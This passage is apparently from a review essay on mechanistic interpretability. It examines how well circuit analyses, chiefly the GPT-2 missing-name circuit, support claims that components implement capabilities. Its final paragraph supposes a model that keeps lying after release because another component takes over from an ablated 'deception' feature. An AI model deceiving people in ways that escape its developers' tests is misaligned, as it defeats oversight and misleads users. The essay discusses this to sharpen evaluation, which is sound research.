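The conditions do not always hold exactly. For example, some networks may be unable to produce every output. But in experiments the problem appeared even when the fifth condition failed. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the missing-name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Sutter and colleagues' algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, it matched models with random weights perfectly. It could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

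Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a researcher must either make that assumption or allow maps that can match anything.

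Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. An early proposal held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. According to Geiger and colleagues, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that this was too permissive. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a causal requirement is not enough either if the mapping can redefine the system's parts.

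Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction, and Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names. If it had found the network's real record of word order, it should not have depended on which names it saw. The new cases must differ from the training data in a way that matters, though, because the flexible maps did well on held-out examples that resembled that data. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this failure.

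### Where does a circuit end?

The boundary problem is just as practical in networks. To say which heads belong to a circuit, researchers choose a threshold for how large an effect must be, a metric for measuring it and a baseline to replace each head's activity with. Any of these choices can decide whether a head is in or out:

| Head | Included if | Excluded if |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for 2% of the effect | The threshold is 1% | The threshold is 5% |
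| Raises the logits of both names equally | The metric is the probability of the right name | The metric is the difference between the two logits |
| Always produces the same output, which later layers need | The baseline is zero | The baseline is the head's average output |

The last head is like the electromagnet's power source, needed for the task but carrying no information about the names. Wang and colleagues' circuit also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which GPT-2 needs for the task. Leaving them out is acceptable when explaining how the heads move names around, but not when identifying everything the model needs.

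These choices can greatly change the resulting circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined circuits for a task in which a Llama model compares numbers. Changing how results were combined across examples and what was patched in produced a circuit that overlapped with the typical one by only 0.086, where 1 means identical. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that together determine a circuit, including the size threshold, the metric, the type of ablation and the wording of the prompts. For one model and one task, its circuits agreed more than random circuits of the same size did, so they contained some information. But they were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

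Other results are more encouraging. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), moving the threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed a measure of how well the circuits transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points, so the exact boundary mattered little to that paper's conclusion. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure designed to give the same circuit despite small changes to the data. In an image classifier, circuits from runs with different random seeds overlapped by 0.97 on average.

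High agreement between runs of one procedure shows that the procedure is consistent. The boundary it draws could still be wrong, just as a scale can consistently read two kilograms too high. Agreement between different methods would be stronger evidence, but circuits have done worst on that test, both in the Llama experiment and in Li and Subramani's comparison of two methods.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode what a task involved after excluding every neuron selective for it, so a search for selective neurons would have missed part of the organisation. A researcher who has found a circuit of attention heads can likewise check whether its description still holds when the threshold changes or when features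 replace heads as the units.

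## What evidence would justify saying that a component implements a capability?

Rival algorithms can match the same network equally well, so a perfect match isn't enough to show that a component implements a capability. Researchers have not agreed on what would be enough. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Researchers have made several proposals, though, three of which draw on neuroscience.

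### Three proposed standards

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask for an explanation at three levels, following David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's work from 1976:

1. The task: what the system does, and why.
2. The algorithm: the steps that produce the answer.
3. The parts: which components carry out each step.

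Some researchers argue that many interpretability studies find a component that affects the output but don't explain what it does. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but they understood what each part contributed only after they had hypotheses about the steps involved.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not show where best to edit a fact, and Vilas and colleagues suspect that the same gap explains this finding. The middle layers may well matter for recalling facts, but researchers may have misjudged what those layers do.

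Hu and colleagues offer six principles, which amount to six questions:

1. How much does the result depend on the way researchers measured it?
2. Is the chosen unit (neuron, feature, head or circuit) the right one for this behaviour?
3. Does the network use the information, or only contain it?
4. What does the component do, beyond making a difference?
5. How do the components' roles depend on one another?
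6. What stays the same when the task, the model or the training run changes?

One study need not answer all of these questions. After answering the last one, researchers may also have to reconsider their choice of unit, for example if several models follow the same steps with different attention heads.

The website Mechanistic Validity, whose framework and case studies name no author, sorts evidence for claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" into five kinds. These concern whether T is a coherent category, whether C causes the behaviour, how far the result extends, how reliable the measurements are, and whether the interpretation follows from the evidence.

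One criterion on Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page comes from the psychologists Campbell and Fiske. Two methods should agree when they measure the same thing and disagree when they measure different things. If activation patching and an analysis of the weights both select the same heads for supplying a missing name, this is good evidence that those heads supply it, unless both methods also select them for every other task.

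According to the site, a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. This rule is too strict when applied to the site's criterion that a result should hold in other architectures. A claim about model M can be true even if no other model works the same way, so failing this criterion should narrow the claim rather than weaken it.

Under all three standards, showing that changing a part changes the behaviour is not enough to conclude that the part implements the behaviour. Researchers must also ask what operation the part performs. The standards differ mainly over where to start. Vilas and colleagues want ideas about the task and algorithm to guide the search for parts, while Hu and colleagues are willing to revise even the choice of unit in light of results.

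*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that a paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions the claim depends on and test at least one of them. A high faithfulness score does not replace that list, because the score may be high even when an assumption is false.

### Which demands are hard to meet?

Some of these demands are easy to meet, such as stating which prompts and which kind of ablation a paper used. It is much harder to show that a circuit is the smallest one possible. One working example shows that a circuit is sufficient, but proving that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller one. A circuit of 26 heads contains about 67 million smaller combinations of its own heads.

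More computing settles undecided claims only slowly. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the share of claims left undecided is inversely proportional to the square root of the testing budget, so halving that share takes about four times the budget. Some requirements for circuits also conflict in practice. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

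Selectivity is hard to show even when a causal effect is obvious. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the five heads, out of 144, that mattered most for a copying task. Ablating them had an average effect of 0.41 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.03 for random heads. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on arithmetic by 0.14 nats, which is within the range common for random heads (−0.13 to 0.16). The five heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may also have mattered for many other tasks.

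Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes the extreme case of a bottleneck, which is necessary for every computation passing through it but does not implement any particular one.

### Seven demands applied to one circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads, which helps GPT-2 small supply a missing name, is one of the most closely studied in the field. Here is how it does on a combined version of the three standards:

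| Demand | Verdict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability defined apart from the test prompts | Partly met | Ordinary text: untested |
| Selectivity | Weak | Effect of removing all 26 heads on unrelated tasks: untested |
| Causal effect | Strong for right answers, weak for mistakes | Heads that the circuit leaves out |
| Specified operation | Largely met | Negative and backup heads |
| Rival explanations excluded | Not met | Which rivals the intact model uses: unknown |
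| Boundary justified | Not met | Feed-forward blocks and omitted heads |
| Holds in other contexts | Mixed | Other training runs of GPT-2 small: untested |

The name "indirect object identification" describes a broader capability than the prompts test. Every standard prompt mentions one person twice and the other once, so a model can succeed by choosing the name that occurs once, without working out who the recipient is. GPT-2 small seems to do something like this, since repeating the recipient's name often makes it choose the other person. "Supplies the name that occurs only once" would be a more accurate description. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit points out that nobody has systematically tested it on natural text.

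Researchers also disagree about how well the model does the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that it preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Xu (2026) reports in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that the same model preferred the right name on 57% of prompts. Both compared the same two names, so the scoring rule does not explain the gap. Xu's figure also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result, which is a reason for some caution about Xu's other results.

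The circuit does poorly on selectivity because most of the corresponding heads in GPT-2 medium also help with a task about colours. A name mover's activity is therefore weak evidence that a model is supplying a missing name. The head can still carry out a step of that task, just as an adder in a processor carries out steps of many programs. But this reuse counts against saying that the 26 heads together are *for* supplying missing names.

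### Does the circuit explain the model's mistakes?

The causal evidence is strong when the model is right. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates confidence bounds for tests of circuits in GPT-2 small. It certifies high scores on this task but shows that the result depends on which interventions one samples. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the activity of all 26 heads in the circuit with their activity on prompts with three unrelated names reduced the gap between the two names' logits by about 4.7. Doing this to all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68, so without the circuit, the remaining heads favoured the wrong name on balance.

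(Mechanistic Validity's case study lists an 87% drop in performance when the circuit is removed. This is a mistake, because 87% is the share of the gap that the circuit *kept* when Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads.)

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same choices as the model. With the other heads set to their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. There are only two possible answers, so the circuit gave the right name on most of the prompts where the model failed.

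The researchers then searched for omitted heads that could explain the mistakes. They made 63 additions to the circuit, each restoring the output of one head at one position. This raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

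Measuring how much any one head contributes is harder. Suppose the gap is 3 on a normal prompt and 0 on a prompt with three unrelated names. Copying a head's activity from the normal prompt into the run on unrelated names raises the gap from 0 to 1, which suggests that the head contributes 1. Copying its activity in the other direction lowers the gap only from 3 to 2.8, because other heads compensate, which suggests that it contributes 0.2. The second estimate is 0.8 lower because the head interacts with the rest of the model.

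Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads once for each patch direction. For the missing-name task, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the comparison prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. A statement about how much a head matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison prompt and the patch direction.

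### What do the heads do, and could another account be right?

The circuit analysis is strongest in specifying an operation. Wang and colleagues state what the name mover heads copy and what the earlier heads pass on, and they test both claims. Vilas and colleagues cite their paper as a good example of breaking a circuit down into parts that perform activities.

Even so, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, also respond to the object being given, which the original account leaves out. Zhang and colleagues studied 137 mistakes that the circuit reproduced only after they had extended it. In prompts such as "gave a bone to", they replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would read from "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases, but 68 of these corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition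 heads' outputs fixed. So the object can affect which name the model discards, although it is unclear which property of the word matters.

Rival explanations are a bigger problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for small subnetworks of GPT-2 small that could do the task, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the subnetworks were 100% accurate but had only 96 connections in common out of 2,351. The smallest they describe was right 86.7% of the time with three connections, which lead from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to one attention head and then to the output.

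That head is 10.7 (researchers number both layers and heads from zero), one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers. When *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed both heads from the intact model, the gap in favour of the right name grew by 2.27 on average. How can a network that relies on such a head get the answer right?

The three-connection network probably favors "Mary" because it gives the head no information about where to attend. The head would then attend to every position about equally and lower a name's logit each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall more. If this is right, the network uses a different algorithm, with no step that detects the repetition or copies the other name.

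However, Chen and colleagues set all the other connections to zero, which can put the remaining parts into states that never occur on real text. They maintain that the alternatives are also active in normal operation. Removing any two of the three connections from the full model did lower its accuracy to about 31%, so this route may contribute to the model's normal operation. The alternative route is a serious possibility, but they have not shown that it produces the full model's answers.

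Circuits with different connections can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for copying rare and common words looked different, but connections identified using one group of words also worked for the others. The same procedure detected a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so it can tell mechanisms apart in at least some cases. Low overlap between two circuits' connections is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they use different algorithms.

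The circuit's boundary is hard to defend because the 63 additions determine many of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also left every feed-forward block active, so the 26 heads never did the task alone in their tests. Automated methods place the boundary elsewhere. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a standard method misses some of the S-inhibition heads when it keeps few connections, because it gives each of those heads a low score.

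### Does the account hold in other models?

Xu looked for the same types of head in three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. A different type mattered most in each:

| Model | Type of head that mattered most | Change in accuracy when ablated (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Previous token heads | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | S-inhibition heads | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Name movers | −18 |

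In Pythia, ablating the five strongest name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu classifies these heads as mere correlates of the task, which seems premature because they may contribute mainly when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 and made the model score the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

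Xu's results also seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues found consistent circuits for this task across Pythia models of different sizes. Even within one model, the circuit can depend on the prompt's wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format.

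Mechanistic Validity rates the circuit overall as "causally suggestive", approaching "mechanistically supported". On the same scale, its *Case Study* of sparse autoencoder features places them, as a class, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". Its *Case Studies* page gives the top rating, "validated (within scope)", to an algorithm for modular addition in a toy transformer.

The evidence for the missing-name circuit in GPT-2 small is too uneven for a single verdict. There is good evidence that the name movers copy what they attend to, and that the S-inhibition heads help direct the name movers' attention. There is only poor evidence that the circuit's 26 heads, and no others, implement the capability.

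### Rewriting an overclaim

Take the sentence "Head 9.9 implements indirect object identification." Head 9.9 is one of the name movers, so even perfect evidence would support only the claim that it carries out one step. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* also distinguishes between saying that this head is in the circuit and saying that it is a name mover. An ablation can support the first statement, but the second needs evidence about what the head does. Weaker evidence calls for more modest sentences:

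| Evidence | Sentence it would support |
|---|---|
| Attention on the test prompts | "On these prompts, head 9.9 attends mainly to the name that occurs once." |
| An accurate probe | "A probe can read the right name from head 9.9's output." |
| Ablation | "Replacing head 9.9's output with its average reduces the right name's lead on these prompts." |
| Weights, and interventions that separate rival accounts | "On these prompts, head 9.9 raises the logit of the name it attends to." |
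| All of these, plus tests of the other steps and of rival circuits | "Head 9.9 carries out the copying step when GPT-2 small supplies the missing name." |

*FlyHack* (2026) tests claims about an artificial network modelled on the wiring of a fly's visual system. It recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which a claim holds. For the ablation sentence, this would mean adding that the model is the released version of GPT-2 small, the unit is a whole attention head and the average comes from a particular set of prompts.

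### When is a useful label enough?

An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model may not care whether a "name mover" implements anything in a stricter sense.

Varoquaux and Poldrack (2018), in *Predictive models avoid excessive reductionism in cognitive neuroimaging*, argue that brain-imaging contrasts, which study one process at a time, easily lead to theories that hold only for the tasks used to develop them. A predictive model must work on new data, and ideally on new tasks. For example, Eickenberg and colleagues fitted a model to the brain activity of people looking at natural images. The model could reproduce standard maps of the visual field and the usual contrast between faces and scenes.

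Varoquaux and Poldrack think this approach can also support reverse inference, provided researchers train the classifier on a very broad range of tasks. A broad range helps them estimate how often an activity pattern occurs when the process of interest is *not* engaged.

Varoquaux and Poldrack still see a need for categories alongside prediction. To combine many studies, researchers have to describe what each task involves, and a visual n-back task involves vision and decision making as well as memory. Brain data should in turn help improve those descriptions, and Varoquaux and Poldrack call this circular dependence a chicken-and-egg problem.

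Prediction is enough for a monitor that selects replies for a person to check, as long as someone has measured its errors on the kind of text it will be used on. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can steer it, count the refusals and check for side effects without knowing what the steering direction represents.

Predicting the effects of interventions accurately doesn't guarantee control, though, because control requires choosing the right intervention. *ObserverBench* (2026) makes this distinction and tests both abilities on the missing-name heads. Suppose two interventions would improve a model by 1.0 and 1.1 points. A method that predicts 1.06 and 1.04 has small errors but recommends the worse intervention, while one that predicts 0.5 and 0.7 has much larger errors but recommends the better one.

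A circuit that predicts a model's behavior well on average also doesn't help much with rare failures. The 26-head circuit predicts nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers, but when the model gives the wrong name, the circuit usually still gives the right one.

The pragmatic reply is weakest when a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something. Suppose that ablating a "deception" feature stops a model from lying in every test. The label has then helped the developer predict and control the model in those tests. But the model may still lie after release if another component can take over on a kind of prompt that nobody tried. To rule this out, the developer would need to know how the model produces lies and which other components could produce them.
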